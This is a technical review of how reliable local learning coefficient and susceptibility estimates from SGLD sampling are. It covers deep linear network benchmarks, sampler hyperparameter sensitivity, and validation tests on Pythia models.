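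Influence scores and susceptibilities are covariances, which take many more draws to estimate than averages do. When two quantities have no true correlation, N independent draws typically produce a chance correlation of about 1/√N, so halving this error takes four times as many draws. The chance correlation is about 0.05 for 400 draws and 0.16 for 40.

An error of 0.05 matters because people use these scores to search large collections for the most influential examples. Among 10,000 examples with no influence, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.2 with 400 independent draws, and nearly 0.6 with 40. A chain that has not settled makes this worse, because two losses that both drift upward during the run will appear strongly correlated even if they are unrelated.

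Every score comes from the same set of draws, so examples whose losses move together also share much of the same chance error. That shared error can push a whole cluster of similar examples to the top of a ranking, which makes their agreement less convincing than it looks. Repeating the ranking with fresh chains would show whether the cluster stays at the top.

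## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

Checking an LLC estimate against the true value requires a network whose LLC is already known, and there are few of these. The known method for deriving an LLC is to resolve the singularity by changing coordinates near the minimum until the excess loss becomes a product of powers of single variables, then read off the exponent λ. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, but finding them is intractable for most networks. Mathematicians have found them for Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models, some networks with one hidden layer, and deep linear networks. Of these, only deep linear networks come near the size and depth of the models people want to study.

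### Exact values for linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by N matrices in turn, so it computes nothing that a single matrix could not. Its loss is still singular, because many different sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among all the weight settings that compute a given target map. Suppose every layer has width d and the target map has rank r, so that it sends k = d − r independent input directions to zero. The formula then reduces to

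λ = d²/2 − (N−1)k²/(4N) + a(N−a)/(4N)

where a is the remainder when k is divided by N. The last term is never more than N/16, which is negligible in a wide network. For N = 1 the LLC is d²/2, half the number of weights, as in any regular model. Further layers add weights but lower the LLC if k is large enough for the last term not to matter. Ten layers of width 1,000 with a target of rank 500 have 10 million weights and an LLC of 443,750, less than a tenth of the regular value of 5 million.

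The formula can be checked by hand for a network with two layers of width 2 and a target map of zero. The network has eight weights, and the formula gives an LLC of 1.5. The product of the layers is zero if the first layer is zero, the second is zero, or both have rank 1 and the second maps the first's output to zero. Setting a layer to zero imposes four conditions on the weights, while the rank-1 solutions satisfy only three and so form the largest family. All three families meet where every weight is zero, and the largest determines the LLC there. Each of its three conditions contributes 1/2, which gives 1.5. The network computes the same function at a point where the first layer is invertible and the second is zero, but only one family is nearby. Each of that family's four conditions contributes 1/2, so the LLC is 2.

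Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi showed in 2024 how these families fit together in a deep linear network of any size. They label each solution by its rank pattern, the list of ranks of the products of consecutive layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland use this result in a procedure that finds the exact LLC at an arbitrary solution. The procedure searches for the largest rank patterns compatible with that solution's pattern and solves a new integer optimization problem for each. The number of patterns grows quickly with depth and width, so the procedure is practical only up to about 10,000 weights.

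### The first tests

When Lau, Murfet and Wei proposed the estimator in 2023, they had compared it with exact values only in toy models with two weights. They had also shown that repeated runs agreed on a network of about 2 million weights, but runs can agree and all be wrong. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, carried out the first large comparison with Aoyagi's formula, and later versions of the paper by Lau and colleagues include a test of the same kind. Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes:

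| Approximate weights | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

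Each network generated its own training labels, without noise, so its weights were an exact minimum of the loss. The synthetic datasets had 100,000 examples in the two smallest classes and a million in the others. Every run used β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and batches of 500, and discarded the first 90% of its steps.

Furman and Lau conclude that the estimates recover the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million weights, though they plot the relative errors without tabulating them. The result also held when they trained a network by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps and measured the LLC at the minimum it found, which is closer to how people use the estimator.

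Furman and Lau tuned the step size once for each size class, which did not suit every network in the class. Some networks had much lower average acceptance probabilities than others of similar size, which suggests that their steps were too large. Some chains diverged. There are fewer networks at the largest size because of both these failures and a limited computing budget, and Furman and Lau do not separate the two effects.

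The comparison itself is also a problem, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all solutions, whereas Furman and Lau measured the LLC at a random solution, where it can be higher. They reduced each layer's rank independently with probability one half, so the layers usually had different ranks. In the example with ten layers of width 1,000, if one layer has rank 500 and the other nine are invertible, the true LLC at that point is 500,000. The formula still gives 443,750, so a perfect estimate would look 13% too high. Furman and Lau acknowledge the distinction and say they expect the two values to be close.

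For equal widths, the LLC at any solution is at most d²/2, and the formula always gives at least half of that, so the mismatch is less than a factor of two. The comparison was therefore precise enough to show that the estimator gets the scale right, whereas half the number of weights would have been wrong by a factor of ten or more in many of these networks. It could not establish an accuracy of a few percent.

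In a separate experiment, Furman and Lau isolated the sampler's errors by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which computes gradients on the whole dataset and includes the accept-or-reject test that SGLD omits. Their test network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and ten outputs, or roughly 800 weights. They gave both samplers a step size of 10⁻⁵, used batches of 32 for SGLD, and varied the dataset from 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates agreed at every dataset size, and SGLD needed far less computation on the large datasets.

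So batch noise and step-size bias caused little error in that network at that step size. The comparison cannot detect errors that the samplers share, because both started from the same weights and targeted the same tempered posterior. If that posterior's average differed from the true LLC, both estimates would be wrong by the same amount.

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate while linear networks learned a target of rank 5 from very small initial weights. Such networks learn in jumps, each of which raises the rank of the product of their weight matrices, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop in the loss. To make every checkpoint an exact minimum, they replaced the training labels with the checkpoint's own outputs, much as Ji and colleagues later did with language models. They ran only 100 sampling steps per checkpoint, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the estimator detects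 changes in structure than that its values are accurate.

### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland remove the ambiguity about the reference value by choosing the points at which they measure. At their "special points", the LLC equals the minimum given by Aoyagi's formula. To construct one, they give every layer the same rank, line up the zeroed directions from layer to layer, and then hide this structure with random changes of basis between layers. They can do this in networks as large as the sampler can handle. At generic points, the layers have different ranks and the zeroed directions do not line up. These points are less degenerate, and their exact LLC comes from the slower rank-pattern procedure and is available only for small networks.

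The comparison covered five samplers, including plain SGLD and SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning. A third, AdamSGLD, also uses preconditioning but replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. SGHMC (stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gives the weights a velocity that carries over between gradient updates and is reduced by friction. SGNHT (the stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) adjusts that friction as it runs to keep the average speed at its intended level.

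The special-point tests covered four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million weights, with 100 random problems each. Every estimate came from a single chain of 50,000 steps with the first 90% discarded. Batch size, γ and β matched those of Furman and Lau, while the step size varied. For each sampler and step size, Hitchcock and Hoogland plot the average relative error, its standard deviation over networks, and the share of runs that ended in a numerical failure. These are the patterns they report:

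| Sampler | Special points in large networks | Small networks |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Average error near zero only at step sizes where many runs fail | Too low and variable at special points, good at generic ones |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes, then fails abruptly | Too high at generic points, mildly so at special ones |
| AdamSGLD | Accurate over a wide range, then worsens gradually | Same pattern as RMSProp |
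| SGHMC | Accurate on average over a narrower range | Accurate at both kinds of point, more precise at generic ones |
| SGNHT | Accurate on average over a narrower range | Same pattern as SGHMC |

The two samplers with separate step sizes also had the best combination of low average error and low spread from 1 million weights upwards, though their lead was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million. At 100,000 weights their lead was less clear, and in the small networks used to compare special and generic points, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Because the ranking changes this much with size, it is a weak guide to which sampler would do best on a model ten or a hundred times larger than any in the benchmark.

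Plain SGLD's average error covers only the networks on which the chain did not diverge, because a failed run produces no estimate. These networks may not be typical, since chains are more likely to diverge on networks with steep directions, for the reasons given in the previous section. An average near zero can also hide large errors that cancel. If half the estimates were 30% too high and half 30% too low, the average error would be zero even though every estimate was too inaccurate to use.

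SGLD's estimates were too low at special points in small networks, and larger steps mostly produced more failures. A likely reason is that the zeroed directions of all N layers line up at these points. The loss in those directions depends on a product of N small matrices, so it grows as the 2N-th power of the distance and is almost flat near the starting weights. The chain has to drift a long way on noise alone before the loss rises noticeably, and until then the average loss and the LLC estimate are too low. Larger steps would speed up the drift, but they would make the chain unstable in steep directions elsewhere in the network.

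The preconditioned samplers, by contrast, overestimated the LLC at generic points. Their estimates there had a small spread, so repeating the runs would not have exposed the error. Hitchcock and Hoogland say they have no explanation for the overestimates. The sign of the error therefore depends on both the sampler and the degeneracy of the point, and degeneracy is what the LLC is supposed to measure. Someone comparing two checkpoints could mistake a change in the sampler's error for a change in the model.

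For many uses, only the order of the estimates matters. Hitchcock and Hoogland measure how often estimates get the order right with the order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true LLCs. If three networks have true values of 100, 200 and 300 and estimates of 130, 120 and 400, two of the three pairs are in the right order and the rate is 67%. Random estimates would score about 50%.

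In the larger networks, the preconditioned samplers kept high order-preservation rates over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also reached good rates at step sizes too small to give accurate values. This is consistent with a chain that has not settled, because estimates that are all too low by a similar fraction stay in the same order.

The benchmark result is encouraging for people who track LLCs through training, but their task is harder. The benchmark networks have randomly chosen widths and depths, and the LLC grows roughly with the square of the width, so most pairs of networks have very different true LLCs. Two checkpoints of one language model have the same architecture, and their LLCs may differ by only a few percent.

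To compare special and generic points, Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size that had produced the most accurate estimates on average, which they could identify only because they knew the true values. For a language model, researchers have to choose the step size using loss traces and acceptance probabilities, so errors could be larger than in the benchmark.

### The preconditioned update

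Furman and Lau had already shown that separate step sizes can matter a lot. They rescaled adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which doesn't change its predictions or its true LLC. The estimate also stayed the same, up to sampling noise, but only because they set the weights' step sizes by hand to compensate for the rescaling. In practice, the sampler has to find suitable step sizes automatically.

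RMSProp preconditioning does this by keeping a running average v of each weight's squared gradient. For weight i, with current gradient g_i, each step is

v_i ← b·v_i + (1 − b)·g_i²

ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a)

new w_i = w_i − (ε_i/2) · [ nβ·g_i + γ(w_i − w*_i) ] + N(0, ε_i)

where b is a number slightly below 1 and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The full algorithm also corrects v for its starting value.) A weight with large gradients gets both a smaller pull and less noise. Only the gradient of the loss enters v, so the spring does not affect the step sizes.

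On a quadratic loss with a weak spring, the product of step size and curvature determines both stability and settling time. With a common step size, this product is 10,000 times larger in a direction of curvature 1 than in one of curvature 0.0001. If it is 0.4 in the steep direction, the shallow one needs about 50,000 steps to settle. Typical gradients near a minimum grow as the square root of the curvature, so dividing each direction's step size by its typical gradient size reduces the factor of 10,000 to 100, and the shallow direction then needs about 500 steps. This greatly widens the range of step sizes that keep the steep direction stable while letting the shallow one settle.

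Preconditioning also limits how far the gradient can move a weight in one step. Since v_i is always at least (1 − b)g_i², the ratio of the gradient to √v_i cannot exceed 1/√(1 − b) in magnitude, which is 10 for b = 0.99. The gradient then moves a weight by at most 5εnβ per step, however steep the loss is. In the earlier u⁴ example, where plain SGLD overshot from 4 to −8.8, this limit would be 0.5.

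Separate step sizes should help most when steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. Few do in this benchmark, because it applies random changes of basis. Much of the improvement may therefore come from this cap and from differences in scale between layers.

A weight with almost no gradient has the opposite problem. Its step size can rise towards ε/a, where the spring alone may make it unstable. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that above a certain step size, the preconditioned sampler's loss traces spiked and its estimates were orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible LLC for a network with d weights. They count this as an advantage, because the failure is obvious even when the true value is unknown. AdamSGLD's failure is harder to notice, because its estimates worsen gradually while its loss traces still look reasonable.

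Preconditioning also makes the estimates less accurate. When the step size depends on the current weights, an exact sampler needs an extra drift term, which this update omits. Without that term, a chain spends too much time where its steps are short. If the step size along one quadratic direction were inversely proportional to the current gradient, the chain would spend too much time far from the minimum, and that direction's contribution to the LLC would double. The running average weakens the effect, especially in directions that settle quickly. This bias has the right sign to explain the overestimates at generic points, but it does not explain why the overestimates are so much smaller at special points.

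### From linear networks to transformers

Part of a transformer resembles a deep linear network. In a standard attention head, two weight matrices determine which positions to read from, and they affect the calculation only through their product. But transformers also have degeneracies that linear networks lack. Hitchcock and Hoogland list several that arise in nonlinear networks, such as units that never activate, pairs of units with identical incoming weights, and normalization layers that cancel any rescaling of their input. They accept that linear networks may not represent all of these. On a small transformer, where no exact value was available, they could check only that the preconditioned sampler was steadier.

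The settings also limit what the linear-network tests show about language models. Furman and Lau drew each input uniformly from −10 to 10, which in a one-layer network gives every weight a curvature of about 67. At nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, a direction with that curvature contributes almost exactly 1/2 to the estimate, as does a direction of curvature 1. At the nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100 that Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model, a direction of curvature 1 contributes only 0.09. The linear tests therefore use settings at which the posterior average should be close to the true LLC, so they mainly measure the sampler's errors. Good results on them do not show that the estimate would be accurate for a language model sampled at a much lower nβ, even if the sampler works equally well on it.

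All these tests also use networks that can reproduce their target exactly, and they start from or train to a minimum with essentially no excess loss. Language models meet neither condition. The tests cover only the LLC. Flat directions affect covariances more than they affect the LLC, so an accurate LLC is weak evidence that the influence scores and susceptibilities computed from the same chain are accurate.

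Outside linear networks, exact LLCs are known only for small models. Chen, Lau and colleagues compared theoretical and estimated LLCs in 2023 in a toy model of superposition, a small nonlinear network that has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. When Furman and Lau wrote in early 2024, nobody had calculated the exact LLC of any deep nonlinear network. A ReLU network whose units are all active behaves like a linear network near its current weights, so exact values could carry over, but it would have the same degeneracies as the linear networks already tested.

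Lau and colleagues are more cautious about nonlinear networks. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they note that they cannot calibrate the estimates because the true LLC is unknown. They compare only runs that differ in a single training setting, and find that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum are each associated with a lower estimate and better test accuracy.

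## How much do the answers depend on the sampler's settings?

Nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, so researchers choose the sampler's settings by how its runs behave. They usually try a grid of step sizes and values of nβ, look for a region where the estimate stops changing, and inspect the loss traces there. They then use the same settings at every checkpoint they compare.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tuned their sampler in this way. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on short regression problems, where the model predicts the next output from examples generated by a hidden linear rule. When the training data came from an intermediate number of rules, the models first learned a method that works for any rule, then switched to rules they had memorized. Carroll and colleagues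 explain the switch as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. To test this, they needed LLC estimates that were comparable across training, and used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01.

One check on the sampler is to vary the step size, with the number of steps fixed, and look for a range where the estimate stays flat. The smallest steps barely move the weights, so the estimate is near zero. It rises as larger steps let more directions in weight space settle, and it may level off before the steps become too large and the chain fails. People choose a step size just past the "elbow", the bend where the curve flattens.

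Varying nβ tests whether the estimate measures the intended quantity. If the posterior is tight enough, the average excess loss falls in proportion to 1/nβ, so the estimate, which is nβ times that loss, stays constant. If a strong spring or a short run keeps the weights near w* instead, the excess loss hardly changes and the estimate rises in proportion to nβ.

The estimate for a large network may never plateau as nβ increases. Ji and colleagues calculated the quadratic part of the estimate for the components of Pythia-1B, and it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ from 10,000 to a million, and faster after that. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, so more directions kept contributing as nβ/γ rose. In such a network, the choice of nβ sets the cutoff for which directions contribute to the estimate.

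*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes the visual check in the most detail, for two small transformers trained on simulated physical systems. A healthy loss trace rises above the loss at w* and then fluctuates around a stable mean. The researchers rejected a setting if its traces had large spikes, kept drifting or stayed correlated over many steps, or if different chains levelled off at different losses. They swept the step size, nβ and γ on a logarithmic scale at several checkpoints until one combination passed at all of them. If none did, they used longer chains or larger batches. They then ran the sampler at every checkpoint with the chosen combination and inspected those traces too.

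They report that the three settings have to be tuned together, which rules out most combinations. They also acknowledge that they did not systematically study how much their results depend on these settings.

### Step size

A bad step size is not always visible. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this on a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. They estimated the LLCs of individual heads throughout training, using plain SGLD and the RMSProp-preconditioned version at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003.

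The preconditioned sampler produced consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the steps were too large, it returned a numerical error instead of an estimate. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values, so a researcher who tried only one step size might have had no reason to doubt them.

The comparison could only measure consistency, because the true values were unknown. The published curves also cover just one head, the second in the third layer. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, as when the preconditioned sampler steadily overestimated in some deep linear networks. The test is therefore better evidence against relying on plain SGLD than for trusting the preconditioned sampler.

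### Inverse temperature and localization

By the quadratic formula derived earlier, raising nβ makes weakly curved directions count for more, and raising γ makes them count for less.

Ji and colleagues changed the inverse temperature (nβ) and the permitted spread of the weights (set by γ) by factors of two in 18 components of Pythia-1B, using a sampler with an accept-or-reject test. The estimates changed almost exactly in proportion to nβ/γ, with a median deviation of at most 3.6%, so doubling nβ nearly doubled the estimate. The ranking of the components barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.975.

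Under other settings, γ has almost no effect. Ji and colleagues also ran plain SGLD on every component, with a step size ε of 0.000025 and, for a single attention head, γ = 0.012. The spring takes about 2/(εγ) steps to act, or 6.7 million at these settings, but each chain ran for only 160. Over 160 steps, the noise spreads a free weight by about 0.06, whereas the posterior formula allows a spread of 9. Making γ ten times larger or smaller would have changed almost nothing, while doubling the number of steps would have increased the spread by about 40%.

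The γ of 0.01 that Carroll and colleagues used allows a spread of 10 along a flat direction, far larger than a typical trained weight. A pull that weak cannot keep the sampler local by itself, so either the loss has to confine the weights or the run has to end before they move far.

### Chain length and the averaging window

Users also decide which steps to average, and their choices vary widely. For one of its two models, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* lists 10,240 steps per chain, of which the first 9,728 are burn-in. Hoogland and colleagues list no burn-in for their language model.

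Ji and colleagues measured how including burn-in steps affected the estimates from their SGLD runs on Pythia-1B. The runs covered 128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks (layers that process each position in the text separately) at 154 checkpoints. Each chain took 100 steps intended as burn-in and then 60 more, but the reported estimate averaged all 160. For 20,654 combinations of component and checkpoint, they recomputed the estimate from the last 60 steps alone.

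Among estimates originally above 0.1, the new values were larger by a median factor of 1.89. The ranking of the components hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two versions. In 90.5% of the runs, the loss was still rising during those last 60 steps, meaning its average was higher over the second half than over the first.

These chains appear to have been far from settling. If they had settled within a few steps, the average excess loss over the last 60 steps would have been about equal to the average over all 160. If the weights had simply spread out over a quadratic loss, the excess loss would have grown linearly with the number of steps, and the first average would have been 1.62 times the second. The measured ratio was 1.89, so the loss in a typical run was probably rising faster than linearly. Ji and colleagues therefore treat the results as responses to a run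 of a particular length, and used a different sampler when they wanted posterior averages.

A chain far from convergence can also produce the near-perfect rank correlation, so the correlation doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. Early in a run, the noise spreads the weights about equally in every direction, and each component's excess loss is roughly proportional to its total curvature times the number of steps. Averaging over later steps therefore multiplies every estimate by about the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

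Suppose component A has 10 directions of curvature 1, and component B has 100 directions of curvature 0.05. A has twice the total curvature, but B has ten times as many constrained directions. With nβ = 100, γ = 1 and a step size of 0.0001, the expected estimates from draws at different points in the run are:

| Steps taken | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
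| 1,000 | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| Fully settled | 5.0 | 41.7 |

The true LLCs are 5 for A and 50 for B, but A's estimate is higher in every window within the first 100 steps. The order reverses soon afterwards, and by the end B's estimate is more than eight times A's.

Ji and colleagues compared each component's estimates through training with a separate measure of how well the network kept track of nested brackets. The median correlation was 0.713 using all steps and 0.728 using only the last 60. The correlation was therefore similar for both windows, but this doesn't establish whether the LLC explains it.

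### Batch size and the choice of weights

Larger batches reduce the unintended noise in the gradient. Furman and Lau checked for errors from this noise in a network of only about 800 weights, and there is less evidence for transformers.

Batch size can also change the target distribution. Under the rule nβ = m/log m, which Hoogland and colleagues used, increasing the batch size m from 100 to 1,000 to reduce noise also raises nβ from 21.7 to about 145. Comparing chains won't always reveal batch effects. In the SGLD runs on Pythia-1B, both chains received the same batches in the same order, so their estimates could agree while sharing any error from those batches.

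The result can depend strongly on which weights the sampler is allowed to move. One of the models in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles. The researchers estimated how its expected loss would respond if training gave more weight to states with strong collision forces. When the sampler could move only the attention heads, this susceptibility changed from positive to negative at the point in training where the model's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. When it could move all the weights, the susceptibility stayed flat.

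Both results can be correct, because they answer different questions. The researchers had good reason to look at attention, the only part of the model that passes information between particles. The paper reports both results, but a reader who saw only the first could easily overestimate the method's sensitivity.

When the sampler moves more weights, its other settings usually need new values. Ji and colleagues calibrated their sampler on attention heads at one early checkpoint, then adjusted the settings by hand for larger parts of the model. For the whole of Pythia-1B, they used a step size one fifth as large as for a single head and a γ about eight times as large. A comparison between one head and the full network therefore also includes the effect of these changes.

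### Published settings side by side

The next table orders published settings by γ/nβ. In the quadratic formula, this ratio is the curvature at which a direction contributes half of its full share to the LLC estimate. The last column gives the posterior's spread along a flat direction, which the chain may not run long enough to reach.

| Model | Source | nβ | γ | γ/nβ | Flat-direction spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
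| Deep linear networks, about 100 million weights | Lau and colleagues | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 1 |
| Regression transformer, 2.65 million weights | Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00033 | 10 |
| Particle simulator, 433,000 weights | *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* | 1,385 | 1 | 0.00072 | 1 |
| Pythia-1B, one attention head | Ji and colleagues | 1.77 | 0.012 | 0.0068 | 9.1 |
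| Lattice model, 15 million weights | *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-1B, all weights | Ji and colleagues | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.056 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B, attention weights | Kreer and colleagues | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 |
| Language model, about 3 million weights | Hoogland and colleagues | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | Wang and colleagues | 300 | 50,000 | 167 | 0.0045 |

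The ratio in the last row is about 12 million times the ratio in the first. With a perfect sampler, a direction of curvature 1 would add almost exactly 0.5 to an LLC estimate at the first setting and 0.003 at the last. The Pythia-2.8B and Gemma settings were for influence scores and susceptibilities, which have no exact limit to approach, so a large γ is not a mistake there. However, an LLC estimate made with those settings would not be comparable with the others.

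The papers measure loss in different units, so their values of nβ are not directly comparable. Carroll and colleagues trained on squared error, using data with a noise variance of 0.125. One unit of squared error therefore corresponds to four units of negative log probability, and an nβ of 30 for squared error is equivalent to 7.5 for negative log probability. The SGLD loss for Pythia-1B was summed over only the positions where a closing bracket came next, about a third of the total, but divided by the number of all positions. Dividing by the number of scored positions instead would make the equivalent nβ about 0.6 rather than 1.77.

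Nominal step sizes also aren't directly comparable between preconditioned and plain SGLD. With preconditioning, a nominal value of 0.0001 becomes an effective step size of about 0.01 for a weight whose gradients are around 0.01.

If we knew a network's curvatures and the loss were close to quadratic, we could convert an LLC estimate from one nβ and γ to another. A single estimate is not enough for this, because a network with ten directions of curvature 1 and a network with a thousand directions of curvature 0.0001 can give similar estimates at one setting and very different ones at another.

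### Are relative changes enough?

Many uses of these estimates need only their order, not their absolute values. Estimates that are all half their true size can still show when a new stage of learning starts. Patterning can also tolerate susceptibilities that are all too large by the same factor. The computed changes to the training data are then too small by that factor, and the user can correct this by tuning the overall strength of the intervention, as Wang and colleagues do.

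This defence works only if the proportional error is the same for everything being compared, and fixed settings do not guarantee that. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that each component's total curvature fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rose again late. With γ/nβ fixed, a general drop in curvature moves directions below the cutoff, so the LLC estimate falls even if the number of constrained directions stays the same.

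The step-size error also changes. If the curvature of the steepest direction fell by a factor of 9.4, a fixed step size that initially overstated that direction's contribution by 31% would later overstate it by only about 3%. The resulting curve could show a fall caused by the sampler, even if every loss trace looked normal.

Having so many settings to choose from could also let researchers find what they expect. Four values each of the step size, nβ and γ give 64 combinations, and researchers must also choose a burn-in period, an observable and which weights may move. Several of these combinations may produce loss traces that look acceptable. A researcher who knows when a capability appeared in training could then, without meaning to mislead, prefer the setting whose curve bends at that point.

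One protection is to choose settings by criteria that do not involve the result. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports judging the sampler by its loss traces, not by the susceptibilities it produced. This helps, although judging a trace by eye still leaves room for discretion. Publishing the result for every setting that passed would be a stronger protection, since readers could then see whether a bend in the curve remains when nβ changes.

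A prediction that someone can test without the sampler is better still. The same paper tests one on a transformer that learned to generate grids with a connected path of occupied cells from bottom to top. Susceptibilities for the cells that had to be occupied suggested that sparser grids would be more useful for learning to form such paths. When the researchers retrained the model, it learned faster on data weighted towards sparse grids and more slowly on data weighted towards dense ones.

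This makes it less likely that the pattern was an artefact of the settings. It is weaker evidence that the sampler was necessary, because the dot product of two loss gradients, which requires no sampling, also ordered the grids consistently by density, though its curves were less clearly separated and it changed sign twice while the model was learning to form paths. The retraining experiment tested only the direction of the effect, so the prediction could have been right even if the susceptibilities were wrong by a large constant factor.

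## Do learning-coefficient estimates stay meaningful in models with a billion parameters?

Researchers have no exact LLC to check against for billion-parameter models, so they compare estimates with other properties that should change along with the LLC. The main tests use Pythia, which has public checkpoints from throughout training. Researchers who helped design the estimator found that its estimates closely track how much compression a model tolerates. An outside group compared estimates with the components that carry out one known task, and found that SGLD had moved the weights so far that its samples no longer described the trained model.

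### Compression as a yardstick

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Four of the five authors work at Timaeus, a research organisation. The fifth, Edmund Lau, works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the project. Lau and Daniel Murfet also helped design the estimator.

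Their argument starts from rounding. Suppose we store each weight as the nearest point on a grid with spacing h. In d dimensions, each grid cell has a volume proportional to h^d. If rounding is to raise the loss by no more than δ, the cell around w* should fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is roughly δ^λ. Setting the two volumes equal, and taking the number of grid points per weight to be about 1/h, gives

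bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/δ)

so a model with a higher LLC should need a finer grid. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin region.

To test it, they clipped each model's weights to a range around zero, choosing the range that harmed the model least, and rounded them to an evenly spaced grid. They then looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by at most 0.5 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). They estimated the LLC with preconditioned SGLD, using γ = 300, nβ = 30 and four chains of 200 steps, or 100 steps for models of a billion weights or more.

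Within each model, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer grids. Straight-line fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

However, the fits cover selected ranges of checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues excluded everything after step 90,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps because the original training runs appeared unstable there. At step 90,000, their rounding procedure failed on the models with 14 million and 70 million weights. The smaller model also had a very large LLC estimate at that checkpoint, which they attributed to unstable training. They dropped that model from most of their other comparisons.

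A bigger problem is that nearly everything about a model changes steadily as it trains. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the required grid against the training step instead of the LLC and got similar curves, as they expected, because LLC estimates mostly rise with training. Any other quantity that rises smoothly might have fitted about as well. They did not control for the training step, and comparisons between models can't replace that control because the sampler's step size and chain length changed with model size.

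The rounding formula doesn't explain the size of the effect either. With δ = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Going from 100 grid points to 102 adds about 0.03 bits per weight. In the largest model, λ would have to rise by about 200 million to match that, but the estimates were in the hundreds. They may be a tiny and fairly constant fraction of the true LLC, or the estimates and the compressibility may both reflect something else, such as the overall curvature of the loss.

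Other kinds of compression gave mixed results:

| Change to the model | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Rounding without optimizing the range | Finer grids needed at higher LLC, but worse straight-line fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank products | Mostly less compressible at higher LLC; no clear trend late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less noise tolerated at higher LLC |
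| Equal noise on every weight | No simple relation, perhaps because the weights change size during training |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to compare |

We can also calculate from the estimates how much the sampler raised the models' loss. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss over the draws was 3.3 nats above the loss at w*, and an estimate of 300 means that it was 10 nats above. For comparison, guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. If the draws had raised the loss by only the 0.5 nats that the compression test allowed, the estimate would have been 15.

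So the estimates are implausibly small for LLCs of networks with billions of weights, yet too large for the draws to have stayed close to the trained model. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the method's problems. They compare only checkpoints of the same model at fixed settings, and hypothesize that the choice of temperature does not distort those comparisons.

### A circuit found without the sampler

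Without using LLC estimates, Ji and colleagues first worked out how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets of four types. They then checked the estimates against their findings. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the one that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The fully trained model does so at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

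Ji and colleagues ablated each of the model's 144 components (its attention heads and MLP blocks) in turn by setting its output to zero, and measured how much the predictions changed. They also restored components to a damaged model until it recovered most of its ability, and traced which components acted through which others. This gave them a circuit of 26 components. Its early layers identify the brackets and keep track of the open ones, and its later layers retrieve the type that must close next and write the answer.

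To check this account, the researchers took the components that write the record of open brackets and deleted the directions that encode it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

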